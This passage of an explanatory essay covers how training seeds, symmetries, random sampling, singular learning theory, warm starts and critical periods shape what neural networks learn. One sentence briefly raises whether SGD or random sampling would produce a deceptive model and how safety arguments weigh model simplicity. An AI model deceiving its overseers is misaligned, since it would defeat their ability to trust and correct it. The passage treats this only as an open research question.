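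The comparison is uninformative for deep networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier in training error was about 0.9, which means the mixture did no better than chance on the ten classes. Almost any two unrelated networks would have such a barrier, so shuffled copies and separate runs would match on this measure whether or not the conjecture is true. The comparison is more useful for shallow networks, because barriers for those with one hidden layer ranged from 0.02 on handwritten digits to 0.49 on CIFAR-10.

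### Searching for the right order

Ainsworth and colleagues developed faster ways to search for an order that removes the barrier. One pairs each unit in the first network with the unit in the second whose incoming and outgoing weights are most similar. It works through the layers one at a time and repeats until the pairings stop changing. This takes seconds and needs no data. Another method runs the same inputs through both networks and pairs units that respond similarly.

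These methods removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits, and between very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. A barrier remained between ResNets of the usual width. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, reordering lowered the barrier by 67%.

They also merged two networks trained on different mixtures of the same 100 classes. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy.

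The remaining barriers don't refute the conjecture, because the search may have missed a better order. But the results don't show that the whole landscape has a single basin either. Early in training, reordering did not remove the barriers. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions by hand that no reordering can connect without a barrier. If SGD solutions do share a basin, that must be partly because of how SGD works, not just the architecture.

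*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening networks enough removes the barrier without any reordering of their units. When a barrier disappears after both widening and reordering, this is therefore weaker evidence that the order of the units caused it.

Even if reordering can remove the barrier between any two networks, it may not bring all the networks into one basin. One reordering of network A might remove the barrier with B and another the barrier with C, but there may be no single reordering that removes both. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the existing evidence supports only the claim about pairs. The paper also reports that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, which suggests that reordering may bring them all into one basin in some cases.

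*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a weaker result for deep linear networks with invertible weight matrices. The perfect solutions of such a network can form several separate pieces, but reordering the units can always bring any two solutions into the same piece. A path with zero loss then connects them, though it may be curved.

Reordering also failed to reduce the barriers between Kwok and colleagues' disturbed copies. They argue from this that the copies had learned different functions. The failure isn't conclusive, because the search may have missed a better order, and Ainsworth and colleagues' search also left barriers between ResNets of ordinary width. Kwok and colleagues got stronger evidence by averaging the outputs of an original and its disturbed copy. The averaged output was more accurate when the two networks differed more internally,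 and averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes.

### Transformers have more symmetries

Reordering units is not enough for transformers, because other changes to their weights also leave the output the same. An attention head calculates how much weight to give each token by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices, called the query and the key. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the head's behavior unchanged, just as the weights (1, 6) and (2, 3) have the same product. In a suitably rewritten transformer, we can also rotate the coordinates of all the hidden states and adjust every layer to match, without changing the output.

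Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that reordering units alone often left barriers. When they also used the other symmetries, they found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained image transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 language models.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended this to larger models. Its method transforms both networks instead of transforming one to match the other, as earlier methods did. It uses gradient descent to find the rotations and rescalings that lower the loss along the line between them. Language models with 160 million weights had almost no barrier on Wikipedia text, and models with billions of weights had small ones. A large image transformer stayed above 69% accuracy on ImageNet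 along the whole path.

None of the transformations changes what either network computes, so the networks at the two ends of the line are still the original ones, even if the method trains until the barrier is gone. A more important limitation is that a flat path on Wikipedia text shows only that the mixtures also predict that kind of text well. Two networks can be joined by such a path and still respond differently to other inputs, like the linear networks with weights (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 0).

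### Small differences in test scores

Two runs can get different test scores without either being better. Keller Jordan argued this in *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), a study of repeated training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images. Every run classifies 9,000 of them correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. The average accuracy is 95%, and the number of mistakes varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 16, or 0.16 percentage points. Two runs could easily be 0.3 points apart, but this wouldn't show that one seed was better, because either would be equally likely to score higher on a new set of images.

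Jordan found that real runs behave much like this. A run's score on one half of the test set was almost unrelated to its score on the other half, whereas runs that were really better would tend to do well on both. He concluded that the networks' accuracy on the whole population of such images varies much less from run to run than their scores on any finite test set.

Changing the seed barely affects how many mistakes a network makes, but it does affect which images it gets wrong. In the example, two runs disagree on about 500 of the 10,000 images. A user who relies on the answer to one borderline case may get a different answer from another seed.

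Jordan's argument also applies to test images similar to those in training. On such images, the training data largely determine the right answer. The seed can matter much more when several rules fit the training data but disagree on some of the test inputs.

### One hundred BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen demonstrated this in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019) by fine-tuning the same pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a particular task by training it further. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer added for the task and in the order of the examples.

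On MNLI's test examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "it follows" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This usually works on MNLI, but it fails on a pair such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with the subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

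HANS has 1,000 pairs of this type. If a model's errors on them were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, which is too small to explain such a range. The models must therefore have learned different ways of treating word order, a difference their MNLI scores barely reflected.

The shortcut and a proper use of grammar give the same answer on most MNLI examples, so their training losses are nearly equal, much as with the lookup table and the addition rule in the first section. Small random differences can therefore lead a run to learn one or the other.

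The result doesn't show that every kind of behaviour varies this much, because McCoy and colleagues picked sentences on which the shortcut fails. Even their best model got a third of the swapped pairs wrong, so none of the 100 runs learned to handle such sentences reliably, and more seeds might not have helped. Larger models, or training data with more counterexamples to the shortcut, could reduce the variation.

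### Clusters of models with the same strategy

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues linked these differences in behaviour to loss barriers. They fine-tuned language models on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same, and whether a sentence is grammatical. On each task the models formed clusters, with little or no barrier between models in the same cluster but a large one between models in different clusters. Researchers had expected models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights to stay in one basin, as image classifiers usually do.

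Juneja and colleagues then tested the models on specially designed examples and found that the clusters corresponded to different strategies. Models in one cluster behaved as if they ignored word order, while models in another relied on simple cues from sentence structure.

This is a real example of the distinct clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger described hypothetically. It also shows that barriers can be related to behaviour, though the small examples at the start of this section show that they aren't always. The connection may hold here because the models all start from the same pretrained weights. Their units largely keep the same order, so a barrier is less likely to come from reordering alone.

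### Tasks that only some seeds learn

Seeds can also determine whether a model learns a task at all. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small transformers of each size on artificial tasks and tested them on sequences longer than those in training. The scores were often bimodal, with most runs doing either well or badly.

A sudden jump in ability as models get larger can therefore reflect a gradual rise in the probability that a training run succeeds. Suppose every run scores either 0% or 100%, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% for small models to 50% for medium-sized ones and 90% for large ones. A lab that trains one model of each size might get scores of 0%, 0% and 100%, which looks like a sudden jump. Another lab using different seeds might see the jump one size earlier.

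The average score is also misleading, because it is 50% for the medium-sized models even though no single model scores close to that. Zhao and colleagues found that jumps in the results of individual runs could come from gradual changes of this kind. They also applied their analysis to groups of language models tested on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. But their clearest evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, so it doesn't show how often seeds determine what the largest language models can do.

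### Fifty language models trained from scratch

Few researchers can afford to train a language model from scratch many times, but van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues did so for *PolyPythias* (2025). They trained five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each. Together with the five original models, this gave 50 runs. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data.

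Training was mostly very consistent. Runs of the same model size improved on standard tests in similar ways, and their internal representations of language went through similar phases. A few outlier runs became unstable, and a researcher who had trained only one of those would have misjudged what the recipe normally produces.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues mostly measured general abilities and the overall course of training, whereas McCoy and colleagues used a test designed to draw opposite answers from two strategies that score the same on ordinary tests. Models could agree on the first kind of measurement and still differ on the second, so the two studies' seemingly contradictory results may be compatible.

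Even when runs behave alike, the seed can have a detectable effect on the trained model. *SeedPrints* (2025) found that a language model with random starting weights already prefers some words over others, and that these preferences depend on the seed. They remained detectable throughout training, clearly enough that a statistical test could identify which starting weights a finished model came from. Such an effect can be detectable without changing the model's answers in a way that matters to a user.

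### Training recipes that erase the starting point

How much the starting weights affect the trained network depends on the training recipe. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with starting weights of 25 different sizes, using ten seeds for each setting.

With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, every setting reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images. On test images, the average accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this. Under the same conditions, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, reduced the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst settings from 26.5 points to 4.3.

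When SGD used a well-tuned combination of a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the gap caused by the starting point disappeared and test accuracy was 94.2%.

The effect of weight decay is easy to calculate. If each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, then after many steps the share of the starting weights that remains is about

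exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates over all steps)

With η and λ both at 0.01, about 0.7% of the starting weights' contribution remains after 50,000 steps. With η at 0.001 and the same λ, about 61% remains, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how much is left. Das and colleagues found that sums of this kind predicted the loss of dependence on the starting weights better than the number of passes through the data did.

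As in the first section's steering example, comparing seeds alone would not have revealed the 26.5-point gap. However, the experiments cover only the size of the weights and accuracy on ordinary test images, so they don't show that a well-tuned recipe would also make McCoy and colleagues' models agree on swapped sentences.

### What repeats across seeds

The loss is among the most reproducible results of training. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the loss curves of independent runs often look identical, even with different starting weights and data order. Developers of large models depend on this when they use small runs to predict the loss of a much larger run.

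Some circuits also appear on a fairly regular schedule. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, they make "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that these heads form in a short period early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), in models of different sizes. The paper mainly compared sizes and architectures, not seeds, but such regular timing would be hard to explain if small random differences decided whether the heads formed.

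The broad organisation of a network's internal representations also repeats across seeds. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Two layers score highly if, for example, both respond similarly to photographs of cats and dogs but differently to photographs of trucks, even if different units produce those responses. When two networks were trained from different starting weights, each layer in one nearly always matched the same layer in the other better than it matched any of the other's remaining layers.

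This agreement is only approximate. Kwok and colleagues used a version of the same measure and found that copies disturbed earlier or more strongly ended up less alike. Even copies with no barrier between them weren't completely alike. CKA also gives most weight to the main differences between inputs, so two networks could score as very similar while treating a rare kind of sentence differently.

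The properties that repeat across seeds are mostly those that the training data test often: the loss, the accuracy on similar data, the general course of training, and the broad organisation of the representations. The exact weights and the answers to borderline cases don't repeat. Behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs and success on tasks that a model is only just able to learn may or may not repeat, depending on whether the data and the inductive bias favour one rule strongly enough. In these two cases, a single trained model is a poor guide to what training with another seed would produce.

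## Networks found by random sampling instead of gradient descent

All the runs compared so far used gradient descent, so any agreement between them might come from something their training paths share. A stronger test is to sample networks instead of training them. Researchers draw all of a network's weights at random, discard the network if it doesn't fit the training data, and repeat until one does. Such a network has no training history, so if it behaves like a trained one, the path that training takes probably doesn't matter much.

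### The prior and the posterior

The *prior* of a function, P(f), is the probability that a network with random weights computes it, or the share of weight space that the function occupies.

A tiny network shows how unequal these shares can be. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings, few enough to check them all. Suppose the training data say that the answer is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0):

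| Function | Settings | Prior | Probability after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 | 44% | 80% |
| Always 1 | 4 | 15% | 0 |
| 1 only for (1, 1) | 1 | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 only for (0, 1) | 1 | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Copies x₂ | 1 | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Eight other functions | 1 each | 3.7% each | 0 |
| Three functions, including two-bit parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the *posterior*. For a function that fits the data, it is

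P(f | data) = P(f) / (total prior of all functions that fit the data)

Four functions fit the two examples, one for each possible combination of answers to the two remaining inputs. A learner with no bias among them would return each a quarter of the time. Random sampling returns "always 0" 80% of the time, because so many weight settings compute it. This inductive bias comes entirely from the architecture and the range of the weights.

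### Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd digits from even ones. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

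To estimate SGD's probabilities, they trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one as soon as it fitted the training images, and counted how often each set of labels came up. Practically no random network fits 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process instead of by drawing networks. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and its posterior is easy to sample, at least with the squared loss.

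SGD and the sampler mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions found by both made up 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the sampler's. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the sampler. Mingard and colleagues found similar but often looser agreement for images of clothing, film reviews and a small set of radar data, with several architectures and variants of SGD. They conclude that SGD isn't the main source of the network's inductive bias.

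The agreement is less surprising than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also report that each test image has its own probability of being misclassified, approximately independent of the others. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore also agree on the probabilities of whole sets of labels. The test images also resembled the training images, and runs with different seeds already make similar numbers of mistakes on such images. The experiment doesn't show whether SGD and random sampling would agree on inputs like the swapped sentences on which the BERT models differed, or in whether they produce a deceptive model. Some safety arguments try to settle the question of deception by comparing how simple the possible models are.

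The agreement also depended on clean data. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the sampler's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. The average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the sampler. The researchers suggest that noisy labels make the posterior less lopsided, so other influences on SGD matter more.

Even with clean labels, training settings affected the error. With the Adam optimiser, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, because they are small compared with the difference between a network that generalises and one that does no better than chance. But the error more than doubled, which would matter to someone choosing between two trained networks.

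### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the infinite-width approximation in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by drawing networks at random. They used a LeNet (a small image classifier) with more than 10,000 weights, drew each weight from between −1 and 1, and kept a network only if it classified every training image correctly.

Chiang and colleagues call this method guess and check. It works only for tiny training sets. With two classes, guessing labels by coin toss would get all 32 images right once in 4.3 billion attempts on average, and each extra image would double the number of attempts. They therefore used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

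Even so, the LeNet could fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the networks found by guessing did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that solutions that generalise well take up much more of weight space than solutions that don't.

However, this comparison matched networks trained by SGD with guessed networks that had similar training losses, calculated after rescaling the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most of the networks found by guessing have higher losses.

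For larger training sets, they used searches that don't need gradients, such as one that changes a single weight at a time. The results were again similar to SGD's, but these searches also follow a path, so they don't test the volume hypothesis directly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that 11 gradient-based methods and two others each trained an image classifier that generalised far better than a linear model. These results show that many training methods find networks that generalise, but not that they find the same function.

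### A better starting point for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiment and found that the earlier comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for a LeNet and produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies its training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training effectively stops.

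Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check, which samples weights at random. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed, so SGD made less than a quarter as many mistakes. The smaller weights made little difference to guess and check because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number in a ReLU network without biases rescales the outputs without changing which class the network picks.

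They also used networks found by guessing as starting points for SGD. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet SGD improved nearly all of them on the test images. So among the networks that fit the training data, the ones SGD finds do better on test images than typical ones and take up only a small part of the volume.

Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but not when found by guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute this gain to SGD. In the wider networks, SGD also placed the boundary between the classes farther from the images. Deeper networks did worse or no better with either method, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is always harmful, since deep networks can do very well with more data.

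These experiments were as small as Chiang and colleagues', with at most 32 training images. Peleg and Hein also object that Mingard and colleagues' approximation assumes infinite width, which no practical network has. Researchers must therefore choose between sampling real networks on a handful of images and using an idealised network on thousands. Nobody has compared a large language model with a random sample of networks that fit its training data, and guess and check could never produce such a sample.

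### A proof that random networks can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, avoid the cost of sampling by proving what a random network would do if someone could find it. They consider ReLU networks with D layers of W units each, and choose one at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network with d layers of w units can compute the correct function, the random network's error rate is very likely to be at most about

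w × d × W × D / n

ignoring constants and logarithms.

Suppose a network has 10 layers of 1,000 units, and the function needs only 2 layers of 10 units. The large network has about 10 million weights, but the product in the formula is only 200,000. The small network occupies a lot of weight space inside the large one because most of the large network's weights don't affect it. Of the million weights in each layer, only the 10,000 leading into the 10 working units need particular values. The others can be almost anything, as long as the unused units have hardly any influence on the working ones. A solution that needs more units leaves fewer weights free, so it occupies less weight space.

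Madhow and Wang extend the proof to data with some wrong labels, but the resulting bound on the error rate is weak for wide networks. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and each layer has W units, the bound is roughly W × ε. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Parity shows why a proof about random networks may not apply to trained ones. A small network can compute parity, so the theorem covers it, and the number of examples a random sampler needs grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Random sampling would therefore solve the large parities that ordinary gradient descent fails to learn, although it would need an impractically large number of guesses.

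### Singular learning theory

The number of free weights is only a rough guide to a solution's volume. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, calculates how the volume depends on the shape of the loss landscape. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

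The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε gets smaller, so the solution has more volume at low loss.

For example, let two weights, a and b, range from −1 to 1. If the loss is a² + b², only the point (0, 0) has zero loss. If it is a²b², every point where either weight is zero has zero loss.

| Loss | λ | Share of the square with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
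|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| a²b² | ½ | 5.6% | 0.8% |

The volume for a²b² is about 700 times that for an ordinary bowl at the looser threshold and about 10,000 times at the stricter one. The linear network w₂w₁x has this kind of loss when the correct output is zero. If one weight is zero, the other can change without affecting the output, and solutions with this freedom are called degenerate. The value of λ is half the number of weights for an ordinary bowl and lower for degenerate solutions.

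This differs from the common idea that networks generalise because training settles in wide basins. A basin ten times as wide in every direction has a larger c but the same λ, so a degenerate solution still has more volume once ε is small enough. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, also argues that wide basins alone don't explain generalisation.

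The theory also describes how the posterior balances accuracy against simplicity. With N training examples, it favours the region of weight space with the lowest value of

N × (lowest average loss in the region) + λ × log N

Suppose a crude solution has an average loss of 0.02 and λ = 10, while an exact solution has zero loss and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, their scores are about 89 and 345, so the posterior favours the crude solution. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 2,115 and 576, so the posterior favours the exact solution. The preference switches at about 20,000 examples.

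This resembles the sudden change of algorithm in grokking, but N is the number of examples, not training steps, and Nanda and colleagues' network grokked on a fixed training set. The formula compares the solutions' shares of the posterior but doesn't predict when, or whether, a training run moves from one to the other.

### When SGD would sample from the posterior

Adding a small amount of random noise to each step of gradient descent can keep the weights moving through the loss landscape instead of settling at one point. In the long run, they spend more time in regions with low loss and large volume. Physicists call this motion Langevin dynamics. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like this, and so sample from the posterior, if the noise in its gradients had the right strength, was equally strong in all directions,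 and stayed the same throughout training.

SGD's noise comes from the choice of examples in each batch, so it generally doesn't meet these conditions. In the first section's two-weight network, for instance, the gradient is zero wherever the product of the weights is 3. Once training reaches such a point, the noise is zero too, so the weights stop moving and don't reach the other solutions.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes a more limited result. SGD with a constant learning rate first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, this bouncing approximates the posterior in that neighbourhood. This doesn't imply that SGD reaches distant solutions with probability proportional to their volume.

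Mingard and colleagues recognise this problem. Langevin dynamics may take far too long to reach its long-run behaviour, and most of their runs stopped as soon as the network fitted the data. They suggest that SGD and the sampler agree because a search is more likely to run into a large target first. They compare this with evolution, in which common RNA shapes tend to appear before rare ones. If so, SGD should match the sampler when some solutions are vastly larger than others, but not when their volumes are similar. That fits the result with randomised labels, but the argument is informal, and on parity tasks a solution's volume doesn't help SGD find it.

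### How long training remembers its starting weights

The experiments by Das and colleagues also test whether the prior determines the result. With plain SGD and a low learning rate, their ResNet-9's test accuracy depended strongly on the size of the starting weights. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals to a standard size, so making the starting weights larger hardly changes which class an untrained network picks. The prior over functions is almost the same for every starting size, so it can't explain the 26.5-point gap in accuracy.

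Das and colleagues explain the gap with a quantity that gradient descent preserves when its steps are infinitely small. In the two-weight network, this quantity is w₁² − w₂². Training from (1, 1) therefore ends at about (1.73, 1.73), while training from (2, 0.5) ends at about (2.33, 1.29). Both results have a product of 3, but the final weights depend on the starting weights.

Weight decay, adaptive optimisers and the finite steps of SGD all erase this trace, at different speeds. For SGD without weight decay, Das and colleagues measure progress by

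(sum of the squared learning rates over all steps) / batch size

In the runs with a low learning rate and batches of 128, this value was about 0.0007 after 300 passes through the data and only 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why longer training hardly helped. With batches of 16 and ten times the learning rate, it reached 4.7 after 300 passes, and the gap in accuracy fell from 22.8 to 9.7 points.

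For weight decay, the measure is the size of the exponent in the previous section's formula for how much of the starting weights remains. At 0.94, which leaves about 39% of the starting weights' contribution, the gap was still 17.4 points. At 4.7, which leaves about 1%, it fell below one point. Das and colleagues derived these measures from very simple networks and treat them as a guide to how real ones behave, not as a proven law.

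They conclude that in practice the preference for simple solutions comes mainly from regularisation during training, not from the prior. The evidence supports this for their ResNets, where the training recipes that removed the influence of the starting weights also generalised best. But even if the result of SGD doesn't depend on its starting weights, SGD isn't necessarily equivalent to random sampling, because every run could end at a solution that weight decay favours and random sampling rarely finds.

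### Functions that the prior makes unlearnable

A prior that strongly favours some functions leaves little probability for others. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies this with a simplified network that corresponds exactly to a logical formula made of "and" conditions joined by "or", such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and not x₄)". A function's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The network can learn functions with short formulas but not those with long ones, and weight decay strengthens the preference for short formulas.

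By this measure, parity is extremely complex, because its formula has to list every combination of bits that gives the answer "odd", or about 550 billion for 40 bits. But a small ReLU network can compute parity by counting the ones. Which functions the prior makes unlearnable therefore depends on which ones the architecture can express concisely.

The size of the random weights can matter too. For some networks with Boolean inputs, Mingard finds that a function's prior probability is at most about 2^(−aK), where K is its complexity in bits and a depends on the spread of the weights. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If the priors are close to this limit and a = 1, each level of complexity gets about the same total probability, because the larger number of complex functions offsets their lower individual probabilities. If a = ½ instead, functions of 40 bits together get about 1,000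 times as much probability as functions of 20 bits. Random sampling then usually picks a complicated function that fits the training data but generalises badly.

The balanced case follows Zipf's law, in which the tenth most probable function is a tenth as probable as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as probable. Mingard finds this pattern in a range of networks and proves that efficient learning requires it. Too much of the prior goes to the enormous number of complicated functions if the probabilities fall more slowly, and the network underfits many of the functions it might need to learn if they fall faster.

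The thesis also argues that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling in wide networks, and examines when this breaks down and the networks start to learn new internal features. In the infinitely wide networks that the Gaussian process describes, features don't change during training, so the approximation omits feature learning, the part of training where a network's history is most likely to matter.

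## How early training limits later training

Researchers can test whether earlier training affects a network's final performance by training two networks differently at first, then giving them the same final training set. If the earlier training has no effect, the two networks should perform equally well.

### Warm-starting

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on a random half of an image dataset until it converged, and then on the whole dataset. They call this a warm start. For comparison, they trained the same network on the whole dataset from random starting weights. Both networks fitted the training images, but the warm-started one usually did worse on new images:

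| Images | Optimiser | Accuracy from a random start | Accuracy from a warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | SGD | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | SGD | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| SVHN | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The first half of the data was sound, and the warm-started network had more training in total than the one trained from scratch. Warm starting reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple model whose loss is shaped like a single bowl, by less than a percentage point.

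The accuracies are low because Ash and Adams used a small, constant learning rate of 0.001 and no altered copies of the images. They also tried learning rates up to 0.1 and several batch sizes. With some of these settings, the warm-started networks did as well as networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with the weights from the first stage. These settings seem to work by erasing the earlier training, much as Das and colleagues' well-tuned recipe erased the influence of the starting weights.

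Stopping the first stage early did not avoid the problem, because even a few passes through half the data caused damage. Weight decay and two other kinds of regularisation narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

A warm-started network already classifies the old images correctly and with confidence, so these images produce small gradients. The new images produce much larger ones. Ash and Adams suspected that this imbalance was harmful, and changed every weight before the second stage:

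new starting weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

The method is an ordinary warm start when λ = 1 and there is no noise, and a random start when λ = 0. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, λ = 0.6 multiplies every output by 0.6³, or 0.216. The network still predicts the same class, but with less confidence. If there are two classes and the correct one's output was 10 higher than the other's, its probability falls from 99.995% to about 90%. The gradient with respect to the outputs becomes more than 2,000 times as large, so the old images influence training again.

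Ash and Adams tested this by adding CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and training to convergence after each addition. With λ = 0.6, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch each time, and its earlier training let it train much faster.

The gradient imbalance may not be the whole explanation. Shrinking only the last layer also makes the network less confident, and adding a lot of noise also evens out the gradients, but neither closed the gap.

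### Critical periods

Early data may also differ in quality from later data. Kittens that can't see properly in the first weeks of life may have poor vision permanently, even if the cause is later removed. Biologists call this early window a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for one in image classifiers.

In one experiment, researchers blurred the CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They trained networks on the blurred images for varying numbers of passes, then on the sharp images for 160 more. The networks recovered if the blur was removed early enough, but if it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, their final error was up to three times the normal level.

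In a second experiment, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for only 40 passes and varied when the blur began. The blur did the most damage when it began around pass 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. It did little or no damage when it began much later.

The kind of disturbance mattered too. Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting damage, but less than blurring them. Blurring did more damage because it trained networks to classify images without fine detail, while noise taught them nothing about images.

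Achille and colleagues explain the timing with Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Fisher information rose early in training and fell once accuracy levelled off, and sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. When trained on normal images, the network came to rely mostly on its middle layers. Blurred images made it rely more on the upper layers, which respond to the image as a whole. The network could still shift back towards the middle layers if the blur was removed early, but it hardly changed if the blur was removed later.

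This correlation doesn't prove that Fisher information identifies the cause. A simpler possible explanation is that the learning rate, which fell by 3% after each pass, was already too low for the network to recover. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so it may also have been too low to undo the early training. A better test would be to remove the blur and then raise the learning rate.

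They also doubt that the blur pushes the network into a bad basin, because the damage grew smoothly with how long the blur lasted. With a bad basin, they would expect each network either to escape completely or to stay trapped.

Early blur does more damage to deeper networks. Achille and colleagues found this for ordinary image classifiers, and *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports the same for networks that combine two sources of images. In the latter, the effects of early blur remained after 180 more passes through the training data without blur.

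Some researchers had proposed that training first on blurred images might help by teaching a network to combine information from large parts of an image. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the simulations behind this idea with what they considered a fairer method and found no advantage. The original result mainly showed that a network tested on images at several resolutions benefits from training at several resolutions.

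### How networks lose plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns the new data but gets worse on the old data.

Units can stop learning in several ways. ReLU units can get stuck at zero, like the one in the first section's two-weight network. Units with an S-shaped activation can saturate. The slope of tanh, for example, is 0.42 at an input of 1 but only 0.00018 at an input of 5, so a tanh unit with large inputs barely learns. Units can also become so similar to each other that the layer has few different features to build on.

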